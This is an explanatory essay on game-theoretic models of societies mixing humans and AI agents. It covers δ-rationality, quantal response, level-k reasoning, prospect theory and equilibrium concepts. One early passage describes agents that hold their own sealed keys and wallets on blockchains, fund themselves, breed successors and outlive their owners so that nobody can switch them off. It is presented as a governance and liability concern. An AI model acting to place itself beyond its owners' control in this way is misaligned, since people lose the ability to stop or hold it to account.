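# Mixed societies of humans and AI agents: game-theoretic models of their interaction, shared rules and governance

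## What a mixed society is, and the game theory it needs

A mixed society is a population of humans and AI agents whose choices affect one another's results. The AI agents are programs that take actions such as buying, booking, negotiating, posting or driving, often without a person approving each step. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is an obvious tool for describing such a population, and several groups of researchers have proposed ways to adapt it.

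The founder of an AI start-up asked two economists, Tang and Xu, whether games with irrational players have equilibrium solutions at all. He was worried about the prospect of a society of humans and AIs. In *AI Plays?*, Tang and Xu (2025) take up his worry and ask more broadly how people could share, organise, manage and govern such a society. Writing in June 2025, they expected some AI agents to be assistants to humans and others to form independent groups. They adopt, without testing it, a view they attribute to AI engineers, that machines are the rational players and people the irrational ones.

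A mixed society need not have shared rules. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) reserves the word society for agents under shared rules, and gives as a counterexample a crowd of agents on the open internet, each serving its own user, with no common protocol and no way to settle disputes. That definition is reasonable, but it makes it harder to ask how a society's rules come about, because a group without rules would not count as a society. The weaker definition includes that crowd and the people it deals with.

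### Assistants and independent agents

An assistant is an AI agent that acts for an identifiable person or organisation, its principal. An independent agent, which may be one agent or a group, has an objective of its own and no principal directing each choice. The two differ in who decides what the agent does, who gains or loses by it, and who answers for harm. When an agent books someone's flights, the traveller fills all three roles: she sets the destination and budget, pays for a bad booking, and answers to the airline if something goes wrong. The agent is still her assistant if she doesn't approve every click, as long as she can change its instructions or stop it. Either kind of agent can be crude or very capable, so even a simple trading script can be independent.

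A company's fleet of agents is harder to classify. Microsoft, which sells software for keeping track of such fleets, tells customers to expect thousands of agents, maybe millions, too many for anyone to oversee by hand. The agents look independent on the test of who decides, because automated policies limit what they may do and no person directs their individual choices. On the other two tests, they look like the company's assistants. The company keeps the proceeds, and Microsoft requires every agent identity to have a sponsor, a person or group who is accountable for it and judges whether the business still needs it. The sponsor is accountable within the company, so outsiders would pursue the company itself. The fleet is therefore an assistant, and the company is its principal.

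A model also has to specify how many players the fleet counts as. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that earlier models typically treat artificial agents as if each acted separately, whereas agents with the same owner may act together. They suggest hierarchical models, in which both the agents and the organisations behind them interact.

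The opposite difficulty arises when an agent still holds a budget after its owner has stopped directing it. A mild form of this is already routine in offices. Microsoft's *Admins can manage ownerless Copilot agents with new lifecycle controls* (2025) announced tools for finding, reviewing, blocking or deleting agents whose creators had left the organisation. In these cases the employer can take over as principal, and the agent remains an assistant.

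*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes the severe form, in which an agent earns enough to pay its own server costs, runs for years after its owner's death, and then does some harm. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) explains why nobody may be able to switch it off. The agent can run on a blockchain, a ledger that thousands of separate computers replicate, and keep its cryptographic keys in sealed hardware, where even the person who deployed it can't extract them. If it runs out of money, it only freezes, and anyone can revive it by adding funds to its wallet. Most of the paper is design fiction, but on Spore.fun, which launched in 2024, language-model agents already hold their own wallets, issue tokens to fund themselves and breed successors.

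Nobody decides for such an agent any more, and its earnings go towards its running costs. Responsibility for any harm it causes is less clear. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still use other defences, including evidence that the harm was unforeseeable. The provision helps when there is a user or a company to sue, but much less when the owner is dead and the code came from a scattered network of contributors, which is the situation that worries Leibo and colleagues. They doubt that requiring every agent to have a named responsible owner would be enough, because owners die and some hide behind shell companies.

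This agent is independent, or nearly so, by all three tests, though its code did not change when it became independent. The two labels describe an agent's relation to people, so the same program can move from one to the other without anyone intending it. When the tests disagree, which one to use depends on the purpose. Who gains or loses matters most for modelling, because a game-theoretic model must specify whose gains and losses are at stake, while a court will care more about who answers for the agent.

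### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan of what to do, which in the simplest games is a single choice. A payoff is a number that is higher for outcomes the player prefers. It can stand for money, safety, loyalty or anything else the player cares about. An assistant's payoffs are those of its principal. There is no settled way to assign payoffs to an independent agent, and Tang and Xu leave the payoff function of AIs to later philosophical discussion.

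In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. In both cases it is the best response, meaning the choice with the highest payoff given what the other player does. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had cooperated.

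Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies where each player's strategy is a best response to the others', so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Both players would gain if they switched to cooperation together, but a Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from one player's change.

Chicken has a different structure. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight.

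| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 1, 1 | −2, 2 |
| Straight | 2, −2 | −4, −4 |

Now the best response depends on what the other driver does. A driver does better by going straight if the other swerves (2 rather than 1) and by swerving if the other goes straight (−2 rather than −4). This gives two equilibria in which exactly one driver swerves, and each driver prefers the one where the other gives way.

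A third equilibrium uses mixed strategies, in which a player picks among the choices at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose the other driver swerves with probability q. Swerving then earns, on average,

1 × q − 2 × (1 − q) = 3q − 2,

and going straight earns

2 × q − 4 × (1 − q) = 6q − 4.

If one figure were larger, a driver would always make the choice with that payoff. Randomising makes sense only when the two are equal, which happens at q = 2/3. The game is symmetric, so in the mixed equilibrium each driver swerves two times in three. They crash one time in nine and average 0 each, which is worse than the 1 each they would get if both always swerved.

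Oddly, each player's probabilities depend on the other player's payoffs and not on their own. If one driver's prize for going straight rises from 2 to 3, that driver still swerves two times in three, but the other now swerves only half the time.

Real people don't always play the equilibrium. *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* describes an experiment by Goeree and Holt with 50 participants. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. When the stakes were symmetric, participants split their choices nearly evenly, as in the equilibrium. When one option carried a much larger prize for one of the players, that player's equilibrium strategy was still an even split, but 96% of participants in that role chose the option with the larger prize.

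Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one equilibrium if players can randomize among their choices. The proof maps each combination of strategies to the set of combinations that are best responses to it, then uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that at least one combination is a best response to itself. This establishes only that an equilibrium exists. A game may have several, and Nash noted that the players' payoffs can differ between them, as they do in chicken.

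### Trust, repetition and larger groups

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can settle for a hare alone. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the whole difficulty is choosing between them. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) takes the game from a passage in Rousseau and proposes it as the central model of the social contract.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
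| Hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

It is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, neither is tempted to exploit a cooperator, but hunting stag is risky because it depends on the other hunter joining in. If a hunter thinks the other will hunt stag with probability p, the expected payoff is 4p from the stag and 3 from the hare, so the stag is better only when p is above three quarters. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either expects only 2 from the stag, and so chooses the hare.

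Larger groups make this worse, as Hume saw. Suppose the hunt needs everyone and the others decide independently. With ten others, each must be about 97% reliable before joining is worthwhile, and with a hundred, about 99.7%.

Skyrms also shows that repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. His payoffs differ slightly from those in the table above, but the argument carries over. Say that after each round there is a 60% chance of another, and that players choose between two strategies. One is to defect always. The other, called trigger, is to cooperate until the other player defects and then to defect for good. The expected totals are:

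| | Trigger | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 7.5, 7.5 | 1.5, 5.5 |
| Always defect | 5.5, 1.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Trigger is now the best response to trigger, and defection is the best response to defection, so cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. With these payoffs, it can last whenever the chance of another round is at least one in three. It also requires players to recognise each other from one round to the next, which people do easily but anonymous software may not be able to do. *Cooperative AI and Governance*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's summary of discussions at a retreat in June 2024, similarly says that governing agents requires some way to identify them and track what they do.

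In a public goods game, each player privately decides how many of their tokens to put into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. With four players, ten tokens each and a pot that doubles, everyone ends up with 20 tokens if all give everything. But each token given returns only half a token to the giver, so keeping all ten is a player's best response whatever the others do.

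If three of the four players are agents of one company, each token that any of them gives returns one and a half tokens to the company, so its best response is to have them give everything. If the fleet is instead counted as three separate players, each maximizing its own payoff, the model predicts that they give nothing.

### The research programmes

Tang and Xu study equilibrium among players who differ in how rational they are. They model each player's rationality as a weight between the player's true payoff and a distorted one.

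Han and colleagues, writing in March 2026, start from whole populations, in which successful strategies spread and others die out. They want to know where that process leads when part of the population is artificial. Their agenda has six parts:

- how cooperation, fairness and trust develop among humans and AI systems together
- how AI systems generate, pass on and select culture
- how language and behaviour shape each other when language models frame people's decisions
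- whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest
- when selection favours agents that check claims over agents that are merely persuasive
- how firms, users and regulators between them steer the development of AI

*Artificial Social Intelligence* (Tennenholtz and Madmon, 2025) calls for a new field, arguing that work on aligning AI has looked almost entirely at one model and its human overseers. Tennenholtz and Madmon ask what would make many interacting agents good for society. In web search, some agents promote documents while others write queries or rank the results. In markets, choosing which language model to deploy is a move in a game among the users. In lending, they ask whether fairness at each firm is enough to ensure fairness for borrowers, and on the roads, whether human drivers and autonomous cars should follow different rules.

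The programmes differ a good deal in what they take an AI agent to be. Tang and Xu treat it as close to the perfectly rational textbook player. Han and colleagues warn that an AI system may behave just as a person does but reach its choice in a quite different way. Tennenholtz and Madmon drop the assumption that the agents resemble each other. Their agents run on different technologies, and the people who deploy them want different things.

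## Rationality as a matter of degree: the δ-rationality proposal

To put people and AIs into the same game, Tang and Xu give every player two kinds of payoff. The true payoff, U, is how good an outcome really is for the player. The distortion payoff, D, stands for influences such as anger, jealousy or guilt, which in their view change what people do without making them better off. A player acts on a weighted sum of the two:

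p = δU + (1 − δ)D

The weight δ, a number from 0 to 1, is the player's degree of rationality. A player with δ = 1 is the ordinary player of game theory, who cares only about U. At δ = 0 only the distortion matters, and Tang and Xu give the example of someone who drives a car into strangers out of sheer anger.

Economists usually use one payoff function both to predict what people will do and to judge how well off they end up. Tang and Xu instead predict behaviour from p and judge welfare by U, so a player in their model can choose something that is bad for her.

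### Where the idea comes from

The distinction between manifest and true preferences comes from the economist Harsanyi's *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977). A person's manifest preferences are the ones her behaviour shows, and they may rest on factual errors, careless logic or strong emotion. Her true preferences are the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and was in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Harsanyi needed the distinction for ethics because he thought it absurd that people should have the same duty to satisfy each other's utterly unreasonable wants as their reasonable ones.

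Harsanyi's definition of true preferences fits Tang and Xu's distortions only loosely. Most of these distortions are feelings about other people, and Harsanyi accepted that even envy and malice can be true preferences. He still excluded them from his measure of social welfare, but on the moral ground that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help him hurt another. By his definition, a negotiator who still wants to beat the other side after careful reflection truly prefers to beat them.

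In Herbert Simon's bounded rationality, the decision maker searches through the options, raising or lowering the standard for "good enough" along the way, and stops at one that meets it. A δ-rational player instead calculates perfectly and picks the option with the highest p, and her only problem is that p isn't U. The model therefore leaves out miscalculation and mistakes in carrying out a choice.

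### Why an equilibrium exists

Tang and Xu prove that every game with finitely many players and strategies has an equilibrium, whatever the players' values of δ. The proof is Nash's, with p in place of the usual payoff.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem concerns rules that assign to each point in a space a set of points in the same space. By the theorem, at least one point belongs to the set assigned to it if the space is closed, bounded and convex (it contains every point between any two of its points), the sets are convex and never empty, and the rule has no sudden breaks. In Nash's proof, each point is a combination of mixed strategies and the set assigned to it contains the best responses to that combination, so a point that belongs to its own set is an equilibrium.

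The sets are convex because the payoff of a mixed strategy is the average of the payoffs of its parts, so any mixture of two equally good choices is just as good. The distortion must average in the same way. If a player hated leaving things to chance, their distortion would depend on the mixing itself, and a game of matching pennies with them might have no equilibrium.

The theorem isn't a new existence result, though, because once δ and the two payoff functions are given, p assigns each player a number at each outcome, which is all that Nash's theorem needs. Tang and Xu present Nash equilibrium as the special case where δ = 1, but δ-rationality could just as accurately be described as one way of specifying the payoffs of a Nash game. They see this closeness as an advantage because the existing tools of game theory still apply. That seems right, and it means the proposal's contribution has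 to come from its account of welfare.

### Anger in a game of chicken

In their first example, one of the two drivers in chicken is angry and gets a distortion payoff of x for going straight, whatever the other driver does. With the true payoffs from the earlier table, the angry driver's p is:

| | Angry driver swerves | Angry driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Other driver swerves | δ | 2δ + x(1 − δ) |
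| Other driver goes straight | −2δ | −4δ + x(1 − δ) |

If the other driver swerves, going straight is always better. If the other driver goes straight, going straight is still better when −4δ + x(1 − δ) > −2δ, that is, when δ < x/(2 + x). This threshold is 1/3 when x is 1 and 2/3 when x is 4. It approaches 1 as x grows, so even an almost fully rational driver will go straight whatever the other driver does if the anger is strong enough.

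Below the threshold, the game has only one equilibrium, provided the calm driver's δ is above zero. The angry driver goes straight and gets a true payoff of 2, while the calm driver swerves and gets −2. The angry driver therefore benefits from the anger even in terms of true payoff. Above the threshold, the game keeps its two ordinary equilibria, and either driver may give way.

### Guilt in the prisoner's dilemma

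The other example uses the same true payoffs as the prisoner's dilemma above. The two players are close friends, and each would feel guilty about defecting, so each has a distortion payoff of −1 for it.

Defecting raises a player's true payoff by 1 whatever the friend does. She gives that gain a weight of δ and the guilt a weight of 1 − δ, so she cooperates whenever δ is below 1/2. Two friends below that level get 3 each, and two friends above it get 1 each. Tang and Xu conclude that thinking too much does such players no good. The threshold is 1/2 only because the guilt is set at 1, and with a guilt of g it would be g/(1 + g).

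The following numbers come directly from the model, but they are not Tang and Xu's. Suppose AIs have δ = 1 and humans have δ = 0.3.

| Pair | What they do | True payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Two humans | Both cooperate | 3, 3 |
| An AI and a human | The AI defects, the human cooperates | 4, 0 |
| Two AIs | Both defect | 1, 1 |

If everyone in a large population meets partners at random and half of them are AIs, the AIs average 2.5 and the humans 1.5. The AIs do better by exactly 1 whatever the mix, but the average over the whole population falls steadily as AIs replace humans, from 3 when everyone is human to 1 when everyone is an AI. A human could gain 1 against either kind of partner by becoming more rational, but if all humans did so, they would each get 1.

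This assumes that a person would feel as guilty about betraying an AI as about betraying a friend. If she felt no guilt towards the AI, she would defect too, and both would get a payoff of 1.

### Jealousy in a negotiation

The human who loses to the AI in the prisoner's dilemma does better in a negotiation. Tang and Xu (2025), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games with δ-Rationality*, apply the same formula to two players who can divide $100 if they agree and get nothing if they don't. A player's true payoff is the money they receive. The distortion is jealousy, defined as the player's own money minus the other player's.

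A human with δ = 0.3 who receives s dollars then has

p = 0.3s + 0.7(s − (100 − s)) = 1.7s − 70.

This is below zero, and so worse than no deal, unless she gets at least $41. An AI with δ = 1 would accept anything. Nash's bargaining solution is the division that maximises the product of the two players' gains over no deal. Here it gives her about $71, halfway between the smallest share she would accept and the full $100, and gives the AI about $29. Two fully rational players would get $50 each. The $71 is again calculated from the model, but Tang and Xu prove in general that the less rational player gets more of the money.

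They also point out that jealousy shrinks the range of deals both sides would accept. The players have nothing to gain from a deal only when both have δ = 0, so the paper's claim that no deal is possible if either does is too strong. For example, a completely jealous player facing a fully rational one would accept anything above $50, so a split of $75 to $25 in the jealous player's favor leaves both better off than no deal.

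The human's distortion helps her in the negotiation because the AI adjusts to it, as the calm driver does in chicken. In the prisoner's dilemma the AI doesn't adjust, because defecting is its best choice whatever she does. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, proved that in almost every game, and for almost every family of distortions, some degree of distortion benefits the player. They also showed that a process in which the more successful types spread won't eliminate such distortions. If so, there is little reason to expect a mixed society to drift towards full rationality just because rational players earn more.

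### Can behaviour reveal δ?

At best, a player's choices reveal p. Many combinations of δ, U and D produce the same choices, but they can imply very different things about her welfare.

The human in the prisoner's dilemma has δ = 0.3 and guilt of 1. Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change her choices, so we can divide her p by 0.3. This gives the true payoff, minus 7/3 if she defects. She therefore behaves exactly like a fully rational player who values loyalty at 7/3, and nobody could tell the two apart by watching her play.

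Suppose she has cooperated with an AI that defected. If her guilt is a distortion, she made a mistake, because she got 0 and could have had 1. If loyalty is part of what she values, she chose well, because defecting would have left her with 1 − 7/3 = −4/3. An assistant acting for her would have to know which description is correct. If it maximised U as Tang and Xu define it, it would defect against her friends.

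Tang and Xu's bargaining paper reports a business dispute with the same ambiguity. The founder of an AI start-up describes an investor with a 20% stake who proposed to take 80% of the struggling company for 1 yuan. Later the investor wanted its patents and code but insisted on keeping his 20%, which would have left the founder tied to the company's debts. The founder filed for liquidation in October 2024. He isn't sure why the investor held out. Perhaps the investor suspected that the shell of the company was worth more than it seemed, which would be ordinary self-interest with a mistaken belief, or perhaps he opposed whatever the founder wanted, which would be a distortion.

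Harsanyi acknowledged this difficulty in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, where he calls a person's informed preferences, his later name for something close to true preferences, theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly. But he was willing to infer them from evidence other than the choice in question. For example, a drug addict who seeks medical help shows a real preference for quitting, even if he seldom has the willpower to resist the drug. By that test, guilt is a distortion only for someone who, on reflection, would rather be free of it. Some people would, but most loyal friends probably would not.

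### Is loyalty a distortion?

Calling loyalty a distortion is a value judgement, and economists have argued for years about a similar one. People's choices are often inconsistent, which makes it hard to measure their welfare by their preferences. A common response is to treat the inconsistencies as mistakes and work out what the person would have chosen without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that these error-free preferences may not exist.

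One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who received a mug and could sell it back wanted $7.12. Having just received a mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but we can't tell from this whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

Infante and colleagues also imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is Joe with perfect information, intelligence and self-control. They think the display could still influence him. If reasoning can't settle whether cake or fruit is better all things considered, SuperReasoner breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever he feels drawn to. In that case Joe has no fixed preference underneath his actual choices. They argue that economists who assume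 he does are picturing an "inner rational agent" inside a psychological shell.

This is a serious problem for U, since Tang and Xu need a definite true payoff for every outcome. It is less serious where an external standard exists. Infante and colleagues accept that households are plausibly making a mistake when they pay more than necessary for the same energy, because the tariffs can be ranked by price regardless of what anyone thinks of them.

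The philosopher Daniel Hausman, one of the people they criticised, replied that no inner agent is needed. He argued that if Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, we can conclude that he really prefers fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answered in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that Joe weighs health against small pleasures differently in front of a mirror than in a cafeteria, and that it isn't obvious why his judgement at the mirror should take priority. They think behavioural welfare economics has avoided the crucial problem of how to tell a person's objectives from the flaws in their reasoning.

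A more cautious method may escape the objection. The economists Bernheim and Rangel set aside choices that people made with impaired attention or information, and rank two options only when the remaining choices agree. *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021) defends their framework against Sugden's criticism, and Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) also replies to Sugden. Sugden still maintains that most work in the field relies on an inner rational agent. Even if Bernheim is right, the method leaves some pairs of options unranked, so it wouldn't supply the complete U that the formula requires.

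These replies do little to justify treating loyalty as a distortion. The defenders of purification want to correct choices that contradict each other or that people made with poor information. A friend who would cooperate consistently, even after long reflection, has nothing to correct, and Tang and Xu say explicitly that by irrationality they don't mean inconsistent preferences. Both sides of the debate could therefore count her loyalty as part of U. Anger that passes within the hour is a much better candidate for D.

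### When players don't know each other's δ

Tang and Xu assume that players know each other's δ and payoffs before the game starts. This hardly matters in the prisoner's dilemma, because except at the exact threshold each player has one choice that is best whatever the others do. It matters much more in chicken, where the calm driver swerves because she knows that the angry one won't. If she thinks there is more than a two in three chance that he will swerve, her best response is to go straight, and they crash, getting −4 each.

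Players in a negotiation also have a reason to misrepresent their δ. A fully rational person who convinces the AI that her δ is 0.3 gets $71 instead of $50. Tang and Xu suggest that people can roughly sense how crazy someone is, and that AI systems could help by analysing social media. But if people knew that a seller's software was scanning their posts for signs of stubbornness, some would fake those signs.

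*What to maximize if you must* also shows that players who maximise their true payoffs need not win out even when others can observe their preferences only imperfectly. Tang and Xu leave the case of people who don't know each other's δ, and other concepts of equilibrium, to separate papers.

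## Equilibrium when players make different mistakes

A δ-rational player may have strange preferences, but she never makes a mistake in acting on them. Real players make such mistakes, and they also misjudge probabilities and stop reasoning too early. Economists have a separate model for each kind of mistake, and in a mixed society the two sides of a game may make different kinds.

### Quantal response

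In the logit quantal response model, a player chooses each action with a probability that rises with its expected payoff:

P(a) = exp(β × v(a)) / Σ exp(β × v(b))

Here v(a) is the expected payoff of action a, and the sum is over all actions b available to the player. β measures how sensitive the player is to payoffs. At β = 0 she chooses completely at random, and as β grows she gets closer to a best response. With two actions, only the difference in expected payoff matters. At β = 1 she takes the better action 73% of the time if it is better by 1, 88% if it is better by 2, and over 99% if it is better by 5. In this model, therefore, mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer, and only payoffs influence which mistake she makes.

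In a quantal response equilibrium, every player responds in this way to the others' actual probabilities. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) defined the concept and proved that such an equilibrium exists. The concept correctly predicts the direction of the result in the matching pennies experiment where nearly everyone went for the larger prize. In the Nash equilibrium, the opponent makes the larger prize just unlikely enough that the player has no reason to favor it. A noisy opponent doesn't adjust that fully, so the player still has a reason to go for it.

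β depends on the units of payoff, so it does not measure a player's rationality alone. If all payoffs double, a player with β = 1 behaves as a player with β = 2 did before. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found further problems when they audited their own study of seven language models. In one of their games, players make claims about a hidden number and can bluff. The assumption that each model bluffs at its own fixed rate predicted new choices at least as well as every equilibrium they tried, with or without noise. Reframing the game raised one model's bluffing rate from 8% to at least 65% and left another's near 59%. They now treat β as a summary of how a particular model played a particular game.

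### Chicken with a noisy human

Suppose an AI that always best-responds meets a human with β = 1 in the earlier game of chicken, where each driver loses 4 in a crash. In *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games*, Milec, Černý and colleagues (2020) use the term "quantal Nash equilibrium" for an equilibrium between one rational and one noisy player.

If the AI goes straight, the human gets −2 from swerving and −4 from going straight. The difference is 2, so she swerves 88% of the time. Going straight is the AI's best response as long as she swerves more than two-thirds of the time, so this is an equilibrium. The AI averages 2 × 0.88 − 4 × 0.12, or about 1.28, instead of the 2 it would get if she always swerved.

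If the AI swerves, the human gets 1 from swerving and 2 from going straight, and she swerves only 27% of the time. Swerving is then the AI's best response, so this is an equilibrium too. In a third equilibrium, the AI randomises.

| | AI swerves | Human swerves | They crash | AI's average | Human's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI goes straight | 0% | 88% | 12% | 1.28 | −2.24 |
| AI gives way | 100% | 27% | 0% | −1.19 | 1.73 |
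| AI randomises | 44% | 67% | 19% | 0 | −0.92 |

Adding noise to the human driver's choices changes the payoffs, but the game still has three equilibria, as it did when both drivers were fully rational. The model can't predict which one will occur.

With more noise, the only equilibrium left is the one where the AI gives way. When β is below about 0.35, the human is so erratic that going straight is never worth the risk for the AI. Her average payoff is then at least 1.5. She gets the right of way because she is unpredictable, whereas the angry driver in Tang and Xu's example gets it by being predictable.

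McKelvey and Palfrey offer a way to choose among equilibria. In almost every game, starting from completely random play and gradually raising β traces a path of equilibria to a single Nash equilibrium. If only the human starts out random, the AI gives way at the start of the path and continues to do so. If both drivers start out equally random, one path leads to the ordinary mixed equilibrium, with both drivers behaving alike throughout. The equilibrium selected therefore depends on whose noise we imagine removing, and the path doesn't describe anything two drivers do when they meet.

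Who can commit first matters more. An AI that can show the human that it will go straight gets its preferred equilibrium. Milec and colleagues show that committing can beat the quantal Nash equilibrium even in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss and commitment makes no difference between two fully rational players. A player can even benefit from committing to an action that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, because the commitment changes which mistakes the opponent makes. The quantal Nash strategy sometimes gets a lower payoff against a noisy player than the ordinary Nash strategy would.

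### Level-k reasoning

Level-k models describe people who reason correctly but stop early. A level-0 player doesn't think about the other players, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. The standard example is the beauty contest, in which everyone names a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, a level-1 player names 33 and a level-2 player names 22. In the Nash equilibrium everyone names 0, but someone who does so will usually lose, because most people stop after a few steps.

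In chicken, players' choices keep alternating as they reason more deeply. If level 0 players choose at random, level 1 players swerve, level 2 players go straight, level 3 players swerve, and so on. Two level 2 players always crash because both go straight.

The best level is always one above the opponent's. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) uses this fact to test language models against opponents from level 0 to level 9. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) suggests that a language model may retrieve a level it associates with the type of game instead of working one out.

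People's levels aren't fixed either. In an experiment by Agranov and colleagues, participants guessed lower in the beauty contest against graduate students than against undergraduates. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) found that people who played the contest against language models expected the models to be rational. A β or level estimated from a person's play against humans may therefore be wrong when that person plays against an AI.

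### Prospect theory, and games without an equilibrium

Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, describes people who distort both outcomes and odds. They judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point. With the usual estimates, a gain of x has the value x^0.88 and a loss of x has the value −2.25 × x^0.88, so a loss weighs more than twice as much as an equal gain. They also replace a probability p with a weight:

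w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

For gains, γ is about 0.61, which gives a 1% chance a weight of about 5.5% and a 50% chance a weight of about 42%. In the later, cumulative version of the theory, people weight the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome, or at least as badly.

*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) models humans using prospect theory and AIs as maximisers of expected payoff. Such a game may have no Nash equilibrium, because under prospect theory choosing randomly between two equally good options can be worse than choosing either one.

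With the numbers above, a person finds $37 for certain about as good as a 50% chance of $100. If she tosses a coin to decide between them, the result is worth only about $36 for certain under the formula, so she would rather just pick one. In some games like matching pennies, no combination of strategies is then stable, because she is unwilling to mix but her opponent can exploit any fixed choice.

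Waldner and colleagues borrow a fix, equilibrium in beliefs, from Phillip Leclerc's 2014 dissertation. In such an equilibrium, each player can pick a definite action rather than randomise, and the probabilities describe what the others believe about that pick. These beliefs must give positive probability only to actions or mixtures that are best for that player. Any blend of her best responses is then an acceptable belief, even if she would dislike the blend as a strategy. This fills the gaps in the sets of best responses, so the fixed-point theorem applies again. The prediction is weaker, however, because it doesn't tell us how often she will take each action if the game is repeated.

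The simulations cover seven games and three kinds of program, and no people took part. The "AI" learns by trial and error which actions earn the most. The "learning human" learns in a similar way but applies prospect theory to what it has learned. The "aware human" is given the payoffs from the start and picks the action that is best if the opponent then replies optimally.

The aware human shows little about prospect theory because it treats the opponent's reply as certain. It has no probabilities to distort, and prospect theory ranks certain outcomes in the same order as ordinary payoffs do. It therefore acts like an ordinary player that believes it moves first. In chicken, it makes both kinds of learner give way, but two aware humans crash every time.

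The learning human gives a better idea of what prospect theory changes, but it changes less than one might expect:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, nearly every pairing ended in mutual defection.
- In the stag hunt, most pairings settled on the stag, although in the one-off version two AIs settled for hares.
- In chicken, neither the AI nor the learning human had a clear edge.
- In the battle of the sexes, where the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, the learning human never did better than its opponent. In some one-off games it gave way about 90% of the time and got nothing from the other 10%.

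Crawford's counterexample is meant to have no equilibrium when a player dislikes mixing strategies. Every pairing ended in pure strategies, which Waldner and colleagues treat as confirmation.

With the printed payoffs, however, the first player's first action is better whatever the second player does, because it yields 2 instead of 0, or 0 instead of −1. The game then has an ordinary equilibrium in pure strategies, and reaching it is not evidence for or against prospect theory. In another game, from Ochs, the distortions changed nearly half of the choices under two of the three ways of setting the reference point, but play didn't settle at the equilibrium in beliefs.

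### Do AI agents best-respond?

So far we have assumed that the AI makes no mistakes. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six language models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on the same lopsided version of matching pennies that the human participants played. When the models reasoned before answering, they chose the option with the large prize in 95% to 99.7% of replies, about as often as the humans did and far more often than the 50% that equilibrium requires.

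When the payoffs were symmetric, the same models nearly always took whichever option the prompt listed first. Anyone who knew the order could have predicted almost every choice, even though the choices look like a 50:50 mix when averaged over prompts with the options in both orders. Some models worked out the equilibrium correctly and then reasoned that, since they had to pick one option, they might as well pick the more likely one.

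A random-number tool helped the models that used it, and Haiku and Luna came close to equilibrium. Gemma 4 used the tool in 98% of decisions when the prizes were symmetric but in only 7% when they weren't. Against four of the six models, an opponent who had learned the model's habits could still earn about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium. Foster points out that what an opponent learns from one agent may work against others running on the same model.

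The language models made a different kind of mistake from players in the logit model. They were highly predictable and responded to the layout of the prompt, whereas logit players are unpredictable and respond only to payoffs.

### Correlated equilibrium

A traffic light can solve the problem in chicken that noise did not. The light shows green to one driver and red to the other, with each driver equally likely to get green. A driver who sees red expects the other to go straight, so stopping is better (−2 instead of −4). A driver who sees green expects the other to stop, so going is better (2 instead of 1). Neither driver therefore gains by disobeying the light, and they never crash.

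This is a correlated equilibrium, which the economist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Players follow a joint pattern of play, as if a mediator privately recommended an action to each of them, and no player can gain by departing from a recommendation while the others follow theirs. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the recommendations are independent.

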